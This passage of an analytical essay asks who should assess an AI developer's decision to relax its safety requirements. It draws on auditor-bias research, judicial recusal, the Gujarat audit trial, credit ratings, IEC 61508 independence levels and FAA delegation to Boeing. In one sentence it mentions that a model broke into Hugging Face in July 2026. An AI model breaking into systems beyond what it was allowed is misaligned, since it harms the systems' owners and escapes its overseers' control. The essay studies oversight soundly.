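| $10,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 | $15,000 | Relax B | Relax A |
| $20,000 | $180,000 | $18,000 | $15,000 | Relax B | Relax B |

At $10,000 per request, the developer saves $6,000 a month by relaxing A, while people outside the company suffer $81,000 of harm.

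The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that harms add up, that money can measure them, and that attackers don't send more requests once they learn that the filter is looser. It also assumes that the developer bears the whole cost of wrongful blocks. This assumption matters a great deal, because users lose something too, such as a doctor who cannot get an answer. If each block cost users $45 on top of the developer's $5, relaxing B would cost $150,000 overall, and relaxing A would be cheaper up to a threshold of $16,667. The developer's own threshold is the same, because it now bears a tenth of both costs. If users lost even more, the developer would choose the strict setting too often. The distortion therefore comes from bearing unequal shares of the two costs, and it can make the developer either too strict or too lax.

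An average can also hide rare disasters. A figure of $10,000 might mean that one hazardous request in 10,000 leads to $100 million of damage. With 9 extra requests a month, the developer could expect such an event about once every 93 years, and until one happened, relaxing A would look harmless from its own records. Somebody has to estimate *h* with little data, and sensible people could put it at $1,000 or at $20,000.

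### Bias without corruption

Psychologists who study conflicts of interest worry more about an honest manager who is unconsciously biased than about a dishonest one who picks the low estimate on purpose. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) examined American company auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. US law requires listed companies to have outside auditors check their accounts, but the companies choose and pay those auditors. Moore and colleagues argue that deliberate corruption is the exception and unconscious bias is much more common, whereas economists had mostly treated the auditor as someone who decides whether to collude with the client. They use the term "moral seduction" for a gradual build-up of pressures that professionals don't notice.

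In the experiments they review, people with a stake in a conclusion focus on the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically. This happens even when both sides of a dispute have the same information, and professionals are as prone to it as laypeople. An engineer at the filter's developer might accept an estimate of $1,000 after one reading and send an estimate of $20,000 back for three more checks. Each check would be reasonable, but it would be biased to apply them only to the higher estimate.

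People with a conflict of interest usually believe what they say. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared participants' public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. A sincere denial of bias is therefore weak evidence that someone's judgement is unbiased. In 2000 the chairman of an accountants' committee told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that its members "would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being".

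Moore and colleagues also describe two effects that depend on how an organisation arranges its decisions. People are more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves, so an assessor who sees only the developer's proposal to relax A, and has to accept or reject it, may approve a biased proposal that they would not have made. Asking the assessor for an estimate of *h* before revealing the developer's figure should help, though the experiments did not test this on safety decisions. People also adjust their reasoning towards the known views of those they answer to, but become more self-critical when they answer to experts whose views they cannot guess.

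Moore and colleagues also hypothesize that auditors slide into serious misconduct one step at a time. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year and accepts something slightly worse the next, partly because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake. A developer that accepted 99.0% for one model could find it awkward to refuse 98.5% for the next. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had an internal Professional Standards Group to prevent such lapses. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, it could only advise, and the firm's most senior people overruled its recommendations on Enron.

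The laboratory evidence is stronger than the evidence from real audits. Companies change auditors more often after a critical report, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that only indirect evidence connects a company's power to hire and fire its auditor with worse audits. Studies of whether consulting fees biased auditors had conflicting results. The experiments show how a conflict of interest could distort an honest person's judgement, but we cannot infer from them how large the distortion is in a working institution.

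### The rule against judging one's own cause

Courts faced this difficulty long before psychologists studied it, and they mostly avoid asking about a judge's motives. They rely on the maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should be a judge in their own cause". *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces the maxim to the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and to Bonham's Case of 1610, in which an English court held that a college of physicians with the power to punish unlicensed doctors could not be both judge and party. Thomas Hobbes explained the rule in *Leviathan* by comparing a stake in the outcome to a bribe that the judge cannot help taking.

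In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852), the House of Lords applied the rule to the most senior judge in England. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld a judgement in favour of a canal company in which he had a substantial shareholding. The Lords disqualified him without asking whether he was biased, and one of them, Lord Campbell, said nobody could suppose he had been.

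U.S. Supreme Court cases show how large a stake has to be to disqualify a judge. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried alcohol offences and earned a fee only when he convicted. The Court held that this denied defendants due process, the fair procedure that the U.S. Constitution guarantees. A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the Court allowed a different mayor to judge because his salary was the same whether he convicted or acquitted and his connection with the city's finances was remote.

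Of the three, the mayor's position in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) is the closest to that of an AI company's chief executive. The mayor gained nothing personally from convicting motorists, but he oversaw the village's finances, and his court supplied between 37% and 51% of its annual revenue from 1964 to 1968. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this created a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge". Ohio argued that a convicted driver could get a new trial in another court, but the Court replied that the driver was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. Two justices dissented because they would not presume that mayors broke their oaths, and preferred to look for bias case by case.

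These decisions bind courts, not a private company choosing between its own requirements, but their reasoning carries over to some extent. A chief executive who owns no shares and receives no bonus must still answer for the company's revenue, as the mayor in *Ward* did for the village's. A salaried safety engineer with no shares and no sales target looks more like the mayor in *Dugan*. On the reasoning in *Ward*, a board's power to reverse the chief executive's decision afterwards would not make that decision impartial.

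Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, considers the maxim a half-truth. Many American legislators set their own salaries, federal judges rule on laws about judges' pay, and government agencies write rules, prosecute breaches and decide the resulting cases. Sometimes no impartial person exists. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) describes an exception that lets judges hear a dispute if virtually every available judge has the same disqualifying interest. In other cases, an impartial decision-maker exists but costs too much or knows too little. Vermeule asks whether a conflict is avoidable and, if so, whether avoiding it does more good than harm. The answer depends partly on how much a conflict distorts decisions in practice.

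### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best measurement comes from factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned about half to a reformed system while the others stayed under the old one.

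The old system produced unreliable reports. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants under that system met the legal limit for airborne particles, with most readings just below it. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same plants, 59% exceeded the limit. Many auditors had evidently skipped some of the measurements, since plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost roughly $800.

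The reform changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and who checked the results. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

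The reformed plants also polluted less. Their average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system raised the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The proportion of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

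Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a reformed plant than at an ordinary one. Better auditors joining the reform could not explain that difference, so the incentives must have changed what the firms reported.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the reform together, so the experiment measured only their combined effect. They found some non-experimental evidence for two of the parts.

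| Part of the reform | What changed | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants could no longer choose or dismiss their auditor | None |
| Central payment | Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common fund | None |
| Re-checks | Independent colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning | Tentative: after a surprise re-check at an ordinary plant, its auditor's firm reported more accurately |
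| Pay for accuracy, second year only | Auditors earned from $700 to $1,050, depending on how well their readings matched the re-checks | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the scheme began |

Reports from the reformed plants showed more pollution from the start of the first year, before pay depended on accuracy, so random assignment, central payment and re-checks together had some effect. Duflo and colleagues explain why each might have failed alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could keep the extra money or pass some back to the plant. With re-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. The trial is therefore good evidence for combining independence with verification, but it doesn't estimate what independence achieves when nobody checks the assessor's work.

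### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit ratings require more judgement than pollution readings. A rating agency estimates how likely a company is to repay its debts, and investors learn only later whether it was right. Standard & Poor's (S&P) originally charged investors for its ratings. In 1974 it began charging the companies that issue the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, before and after S&P's change.

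Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's, and afterwards the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change.

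But a higher rating may also be more accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and concluded that agencies paid by issuers came to predict defaults better and earlier than agencies paid by investors. On this account, a contract with the issuer gives the agency access to private information, so a more favourable rating can reflect good news that outsiders don't have. Bonsall found that these favourable ratings predicted higher future profits.

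*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies more recent loans, and its results are harder to explain by better information. It examines loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. The borrower pays the agency for the rating, so a downgrade can directly cost the agency's client money, though some downgrades cost more than others. Under Disney's $2.25 billion credit facility of 2005, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing extra, while a further downgrade to A− could have cost it up to $225,000 a year.

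Herpfer and Maturana found that when being downgraded would cost the client one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter fell by 0.67 percentage points, or 26% of the average. The result held when they compared different times during the same loan, after the borrower had agreed to its terms. It also held after a fall in commodity prices, which the affected companies could hardly conceal. The effect was stronger for clients likely to be more profitable. Among companies with the same rating, those for which a downgrade would cost more were closer to default, which suggests that the agencies were too generous to them.

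The banks that made these loans charged higher interest where the conflict was greater. Later buyers of the loans allowed for the conflict less, so the least informed investors suffered most.

Direct comparisons between the payment models give mixed results. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, and ranked companies' risk less accurately. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with the investor-paid Egan-Jones. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, whereas Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Agencies also differ in skill, methods and access, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about the conflict's effect than studies that follow one agency before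 and after a change, or one loan over time.

Investors have interests too, since one who owns a bond benefits from a high rating and one who has bet against it benefits from a low one. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li in which graduate business students acted as rating analysts. The students gave higher ratings when the agency's important client owned the company's securities and lower ones when the client had bet against them. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which some investors want to own and can hold at lower cost if the rating is good.

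A second assessor paid by someone else may still improve the first one's work. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014), a CFA Institute summary of research on Egan-Jones's entry into the market, reports that S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk once Egan-Jones, which investors pay, covered the same companies.

### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

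A developer can answer that it already has strong reasons to be careful. If its filter helps someone make a pathogen, victims may sue, customers may leave and governments may intervene. In the filter example, liability raises the share of the harm that the developer bears. If courts made it pay for half, it would relax A only when *h* was below about $3,333. If it paid for all of it, the threshold would be $1,667 and its interest would match everyone's. Reputational damage could lower the threshold further. A developer that expected to lose twice the value of the harm would relax A only when *h* was below about $833, and would block legitimate users more than it should.

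This argument about incentives is sound, but penalties have often been too weak in practice. S&P and Moody's reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the agencies became less reluctant to make costly downgrades afterwards. In Gujarat, auditors already risked losing their certification for false reports.

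Moore and colleagues' explanation is that penalties are distant and uncertain, while the reward for pleasing a client is immediate. An individual auditor's career may also depend on a single client even when the firm's survival doesn't. The manager of a delayed AI product may likewise care more about this quarter's launch than about a lawsuit years later. Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and the worst misuse of a model could cause more damage than that. Still, the evidence from auditing and credit rating shows only that existing penalties were insufficient in those industries, and faster or heavier penalties might work better.

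Defenders of internal decisions can also point out that outsiders have biases, such as a government official's fear of blame. If the official feels a tenth of the harm but only a hundredth of the cost of wrongful blocks, the official would favor relaxing A only when *h* is below about $167. Between $167 and $1,667, the official would insist on the more expensive repair. The reasoning is the same as for the developer, with the bias reversed. It is only a calculation, and the research on auditors and raters doesn't measure how strongly officials respond to blame.

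Vermeule argues that protecting institutions against one person's self-interest can increase the influence of another's. He also warns that impartial people may lack expertise. Bonsall's results support this concern, because the agencies closest to the issuers may have learned the most from them. Taking the decision away from a developer's staff makes sense only if the new decision-maker can get the staff's information and has a smaller stake, or at least a different one that somebody can counterbalance.

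### From measuring pollution to choosing between requirements

The Gujarat findings apply best to the measurable parts of the filter decision, which are the error rates at each setting. An outside body could assign the assessor, pay the assessor from a common fund and have another team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. The tests would need more judgement than a pollution reading, since someone must decide which requests count as hazardous, but two teams could label the same requests and compare their answers.

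Estimating the harm from each missed request is more like rating a bond. Researchers could detect bias in credit ratings because they had thousands of ratings and could see which companies later defaulted. An AI developer makes far fewer such decisions, and serious harm may follow years later or never, so nobody could run an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's. Comparing estimates from several people with different interests is possible, and would at least show how much the estimates depend on who makes them.

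Even when the rates and the harm are known, choosing between the two requirements is a value judgement. A second team can't check that choice, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Moore and colleagues found that people interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of the side they are attached to, so a conflict of interest probably matters at least as much here as in measurement. The courts' approach suits this choice better than Gujarat's. Courts remove a judge who has a stake beforehand, because it is so difficult to prove afterwards that the stake changed the judgement.

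Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish the plants, and the plants responded to how it enforced the limits in practice. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. This fits the finding that mainly the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution. An AI developer's assessor usually reports to the company's own executives, who can relax requirement A however accurate the report is.

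## How does IEC 61508 grade the independence of assessors?

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software. Engineers use it when they build safety equipment for chemical plants, railways and factories. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. The standard includes a scale for how independent an assessor must be. Its basic rule is that the worse the possible accident, the more separate the assessor must be from the people who did the work.

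A typical system of this kind protects a chemical reactor from bursting. A sensor measures the pressure, and a programmable controller closes a valve if the reading is too high. Before the 1980s, engineers built such systems from simple electrical relays. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text from Norway, many of them resisted software at first because its faults could stay hidden for years and because it was harder to check than wiring and easier to change. IEC 61508 came out of an effort by industry and standards bodies to find ways of using software safely.

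### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be, with 4 the most demanding. IEC measures dependability by the probability of failure when needed for functions that have to act at most about once a year, and by the rate of dangerous failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Rarely needed: average probability of failure when needed | Often needed: dangerous failures per hour |
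|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The numbers cover only some failures. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick, but IEC (2010) acknowledges that nobody can generally put a probability on systematic failures, such as programming errors or mistakes in the specification. A company may still claim that its safety function meets the target if it has met all of the standard's requirements, including those on how to write and check the software. Whoever judges whether it has met them is open to the unconscious bias that psychologists found in company auditors.

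Companies, not IEC, work out which level a particular function needs from a hazard analysis and a limit on acceptable risk. Lundteigen notes that this limit may come from the authorities, the company or society.

### What the assessor does

The standard calls the assessor's work a functional safety assessment. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry body, distinguishes it from three narrower checks. For the chatbot filter, verification would check that each stage of the work produced what it should. Validation would test whether the finished filter meets requirements A and B. An audit would check whether staff followed the company's safety procedures and whether those procedures are suitable.

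An assessment draws on all of these and also checks whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient for the intended level of safety. An assessor of the filter should therefore report that no available setting satisfies both A and B. The 61508 Association, citing a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, attributes almost half of serious past incidents to errors in specification.

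Clause 8 of the standard's first part sets out the rules for assessors. In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a late draft of the first edition, assessors must have access to everyone involved in the work and to all relevant information and equipment. The assessors and the managers responsible for safety must both approve the assessment plan beforehand, so neither can set its scope alone. At least one assessment must take place before the hazard is present, which for the reactor means before it starts running. At the end, the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

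IEC thus gives the assessor a right to information, which partly solves the problem that distant checkers usually know less. In practice an assessor may use only a little of that access. Lundteigen describes a typical assessment as a few days' preparation by one or two people, followed by one or two days of visits and interviews, with spot checks of the main documents. The 61508 Association suggests that the project team name a contact to find and gather the evidence. It also advises that if the team becomes defensive, the assessor may need to be "less critical" and more helpful. That may get more information from nervous engineers, but researchers who study auditors worry about this kind of accommodation.

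### Person, department or organisation

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines three levels of independence. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but can belong to the same department. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation is separate in management and other resources from the organisations that did the work.

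Two tables in clause 8 set the minimum level of independence. One bases it on the consequences if the safety system fails, and applies to most of a system's life, including hazard analysis, setting requirements, installation, operation and later changes. The other bases it on SIL, and applies while engineers design and build the system and its software. Both tables follow the same pattern in the 1997 draft, and IEC's published first edition (1998) lists them under the same titles.

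| Consequence of failure | SIL | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Minimum | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| One death, or serious permanent injury to one or more people | 2 | Minimum for familiar designs | Minimum for unfamiliar designs | No recommendation |
| Several deaths | 3 | Not recommended | Minimum for familiar designs | Minimum for unfamiliar designs |
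| Very many deaths | 4 | Not recommended | Not recommended | Minimum |

"Familiar" and "unfamiliar" are shorthand for a choice that the company has to make in the two middle rows. Five factors favour the stricter level:

- little previous experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- greater novelty of design
- greater novelty of technology
- a lack of standardised design features.

Under IEC 61508, a company building a SIL 3 shutdown system can have a separate department assess the design if it has built many similar systems from standard parts. If it is using a new kind of controller in an unusual arrangement, it needs an independent organisation to do the assessment, and the standard recommends against relying on the department.

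IEC does not weight the factors or set a score at which the stricter level applies. Some industries have their own standards that specify the level. Elsewhere, the company being assessed chooses the level and should record why. It therefore has some influence over how independent its assessor will be, although anyone who sees the recorded reasons can dispute them.

A system that could cause several deaths can have a lower SIL than the SIL 3 shown in the same row of the table. For example, a reactor might have a relief valve and a strong containment wall as well as its electronic shutdown system. If the valve and wall remove most of the risk, the electronics may need only SIL 1, even though an explosion would kill many people. An independent person could then assess the design of the electronics, but an independent organisation would have to assess the hazard analysis that justified SIL 1.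 This division is sensible because an error in the hazard analysis could mean that SIL 1 is too low.

### A frontier AI model on the same scale

The example below applies IEC's scheme to the chatbot filter and the model behind it, although IEC did not write the scheme for such systems. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition does not permit AI in safety functions, because training data specify the AI's behaviour only implicitly and engineers cannot review what it has learned as they would review ordinary code.

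The SIL scale fits the filter badly. In the earlier example the filter received 1,000 hazardous requests a month, so the hourly scale applies. At the strict setting it misses one a month, or about 0.0014 per hour. The limit for SIL 1, the lowest level, is 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 11 years. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the strict setting fails about 137 times too often for SIL 1, and the loose setting about 1,370 times too often. Most people who got an answer would never build a weapon, so a developer could argue for counting only the misses that matter. The developer would need evidence of how many misses matter, and attackers who learn which wordings get through would succeed more often than average.

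The consequences are easier to place. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework involve thousands of casualties, so they belong in the table's bottom row. That row requires at least an independent organisation, regardless of the five factors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would not qualify, because the company's leadership controls its membership.

The factors would matter for a smaller accident, for example if the same model helped to run equipment whose failure could kill several people. The minimum would then be either an independent department or an independent organisation.

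| Factor | A new frontier model | Favours the stricter level? |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with similar designs | The developer has built earlier models, but a new one may have abilities that they lacked | Partly |
| Complexity | Behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values that nobody can check one by one | Yes |
| Novelty of design | The developer may reuse most of an earlier architecture and training method | Depends on the model |
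| Novelty of technology | Engineers have no established way to verify the behaviour of such models in general | Yes |
| Standardised features | Each developer chooses its own training methods and safeguards | Yes |

On this reading, the model needs an independent organisation here too. A developer would probably contest the first and third rows because it has released many similar models without a serious accident. That argument is reasonable for a small update but weaker for a model with new capabilities, as OpenAI found in July 2026 after underestimating the model that broke into Hugging Face. Even if the developer won the argument on both rows, three factors would still favour the stricter level.

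### Internal units and paid outsiders

An independent organisation need not be a different company. A note in the 1997 draft allows a company to use its own staff if they are skilled in assessing risk and have separate management and other resources from those responsible for the main development. IEC repeated this in guidance from 2005, which the equipment maker Omron reprints on a help page. Under the same guidance, a company with too few qualified people may have to hire outsiders even when only an independent person is required.

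The note does not specify how high in the organisation the separation must go. Two units with their own directors and budgets may still answer to the same chief executive, who wants the product released. The NASA safety office that got part of its funding from the Shuttle programme would have struggled to meet the condition about resources. An AI developer could try to meet it by giving an assessment unit its own budget and a director who reports to the board. If the chief executive could cut the budget or replace the director, the separation would be mostly formal.

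An outside firm avoids this problem but can still depend on the developer for its income. Clause 8 of the 1997 draft covers the assessors' competence, access and plan, but has no rule on who selects, pays or can dismiss them. A developer could hire a separate company, pay it directly and replace it after an unwelcome report, and still satisfy the strictest row of the table. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were also separate firms, and under the old system they routinely reported illegal emissions as legal.

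Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says the levels of independence are meant to protect against "self-confirmation bias", the tendency to find one's own work satisfactory. Separating assessors from the development team works well against that bias, but much less well against an assessor's desire to keep a client. Intertek, a testing and certification company, advertises that it can help clients plan their assessments and spot gaps early, and then act as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above. Early advice probably prevents expensive mistakes, but it also means that the assessor may later have to judge arrangements it helped to design.

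The first edition, as drafted, "highly recommended" the levels rather than strictly requiring them, and a company that chose a less independent assessor was supposed to explain why in writing. In effect, the company could exempt itself from the rule about who checks its work. IEC revised and renumbered the clause in 2010, so this option may no longer apply in the same form. Intertek, which works with the current rules, treats insufficient independence as a compliance gap. It says many organisations notice the gap only late in a project, when their assessors already work inside the delivery team and the reporting lines are hard to change.

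### Changing a safety requirement

A company that falls short of a safety requirement can often restore compliance at some cost instead of relaxing the requirement. Suppose a shutdown valve must meet SIL 2, which means it may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed. Engineers test it once a year, and nobody would notice if it stuck between tests. For a single device, the average probability of failure is roughly the rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests. With two hidden failures per million hours and 8,760 hours between tests, this is 0.000002 × 4,380, or about 0.9%, which is within the 1% limit.

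After some years, maintenance records show that the true rate is twice as high. The probability of failure is then about 1.8%, which is only good enough for SIL 1. Testing the valve every six months brings it back to 0.9%. Lundteigen describes this as the usual response, but points out that more testing does not make the valve itself more reliable, so the company should also consider replacing it. Both remedies cost money, so the company might prefer to argue that SIL 1 was enough all along.

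IEC does not forbid that argument, but requires the company to follow several steps. In the 1997 draft, the change begins with an authorised request that states the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. The company must then analyse the effects on safety, including reassessing the hazards and risks, and may authorise the change only on the basis of the results. If the change affects safety, the engineers return to the appropriate earlier stage and repeat everything that follows from it. For a lower SIL, that could mean going back to the hazard analysis. The company must keep a dated record of the request, the analysis and the new tests. Lundteigen describes the main aim of the review as finding any reason not to make the change.

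Because the consequence table covers modifications, moving a function from SIL 3 to SIL 2 does not reduce the independence required to assess that move. If failure could kill very many people, an independent organisation has to assess the change whatever the new SIL is. The lower SIL does reduce the independence required to assess later design work, from an independent department or organisation to an independent person or department. A company could also try to move the system into a milder consequence category, since it has to define those categories itself, in line with good practice in its industry.

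AI developers have changed their requirements less formally than IEC 61508 prescribes. Anthropic, for example, treated the exclusion of sophisticated insiders from its security standard as a minor amendment. Under the IEC procedure, it would have had to analyse in writing how the exclusion affected the risk of theft, and an assessor would have examined that analysis. Anthropic might well have made the same decision, but Greenblatt's question about how many staff the exclusion covered would have been an obvious one for the assessor to ask.

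The procedure still leaves the choice with the company. IEC 61508 requires an authorised request, but the person who authorises it need not be an outsider. The assessor of an infeasible specification can reject the design, or accept it on condition that the company resolves the conflict, but clause 8 does not task the assessor with choosing between A and B. Later assessors must consider whether the company acted on earlier recommendations. In the process industries, a related standard, IEC 61511, requires the company to resolve those recommendations before it introduces the hazard.

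A company that ignored an assessor's recommendation to reject would struggle to claim compliance with the standard. Lundteigen notes that regulators in many industries can keep a product off the market or stop a plant from operating if the company cannot show that it is safe. But where no regulator or customer insists on compliance, the company can disregard the assessor.

Industrial projects also often involve two companies with different interests. The 61508 Association's checklist includes a check that the supplier has told the customer if the early design shows that the required SIL can't be achieved. The supplier wants to finish the contract, but the customer will run the plant, and its workers may be among the victims of an accident. A supplier that wants a lower SIL therefore has to persuade a company with good reasons to refuse. An AI developer usually has no such company to persuade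 when it wants to relax requirements it wrote itself.

### The third edition

IEC has nearly finished a third edition. IEC (2026) records that the final vote on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, when the document was still in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

The new edition extends graded independence to more of the people who check a system. IEC (2025), an earlier draft of the edition that national committees voted on, has a new annex with separate tables of minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The annex is normative, so a company must follow it to comply. In the 1997 draft, IEC set no minimum for verification. It left the matter to each industry's standards and suggested factors to consider, such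 as the project's size, complexity and novelty.

For the filter, the engineers who check each stage and the team that runs the final tests would also need some separation from the developers. That could make several of the less visible forms of relaxation harder. For example, an engineer under pressure to release the model might find it harder to drop the hardest requests from the test set if the testers worked for someone else. But all three tables cover only people who check the work, and none sets a level of independence for whoever approves a change to a requirement.

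The draft also extends the standard to some AI. It sorts software into three technology classes, following ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Class I is software that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that would provide enough assurance. For Class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

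The draft of the first part applies in full to Class I algorithms, and to Class II algorithms with extra requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover Class III algorithms, although engineers can still use SILs for the hardware that runs them. A small neural network that recognises one type of motor fault might qualify for Class II. A frontier language model would probably fall into Class III, since its developers cannot yet show in advance how it will behave across the requests it receives. The independence tables would then not formally apply to the model, even though it scores high on most of the factors that call for a more independent assessor.

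## What happened when the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before the manufacturer can sell it, but the agency lets manufacturers' own employees do most of the checking. A plane maker needs the FAA's permission to depart from a safety rule, so someone outside the company should make the final decision, whereas an AI developer can usually relax its safety framework on its own.

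This safeguard failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It severely criticizes both Boeing and the FAA, and quotes many internal documents. Investigators outside Congress made several of the same criticisms.

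### How the delegation works

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. It introduced the current programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), in 2005. The FAA authorises a company, and the company sets up a unit of employees who act on the agency's behalf. A new design goes through six steps:

1. The FAA settles which safety rules the aircraft must meet.
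2. The manufacturer plans how to show that it meets them, and the FAA decides which items to review itself and which to delegate.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. Members of the company's ODA unit judge whether the results meet the rules on the delegated items, and FAA engineers judge the rest.
5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, with more attention to riskier items, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
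6. Each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA can let the company issue these certificates too.

Before ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were independent consultants. The House Committee describes how their position changed.

| | Individual engineer before ODA | Member of Boeing's ODA unit |
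|---|---|---|
| Selection | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Pay | The manufacturer, or a consultant's client | Boeing |
| Reporting line | Regular contact with a named FAA official | Boeing managers and advisers, who pass questions on to the FAA |
| Removal | The FAA, though rarely | The FAA, though rarely |

The manufacturer employed these engineers under both systems, so they were never financially independent of it. ODA mainly changed who selected them and whom they reported to. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would have, and that this check was gone.

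The FAA made the change because its specialists were receiving many questions from individual engineers, but the new arrangement also filtered out warnings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the MAX's certification in 2019. It found that Boeing's procedures allowed unit members to contact the FAA's Boeing office only with technical questions about showing compliance, which discouraged them from raising wider concerns.

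The FAA meant to delegate the certification of familiar, low-risk designs and handle new or safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Such a high share was not unusual. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

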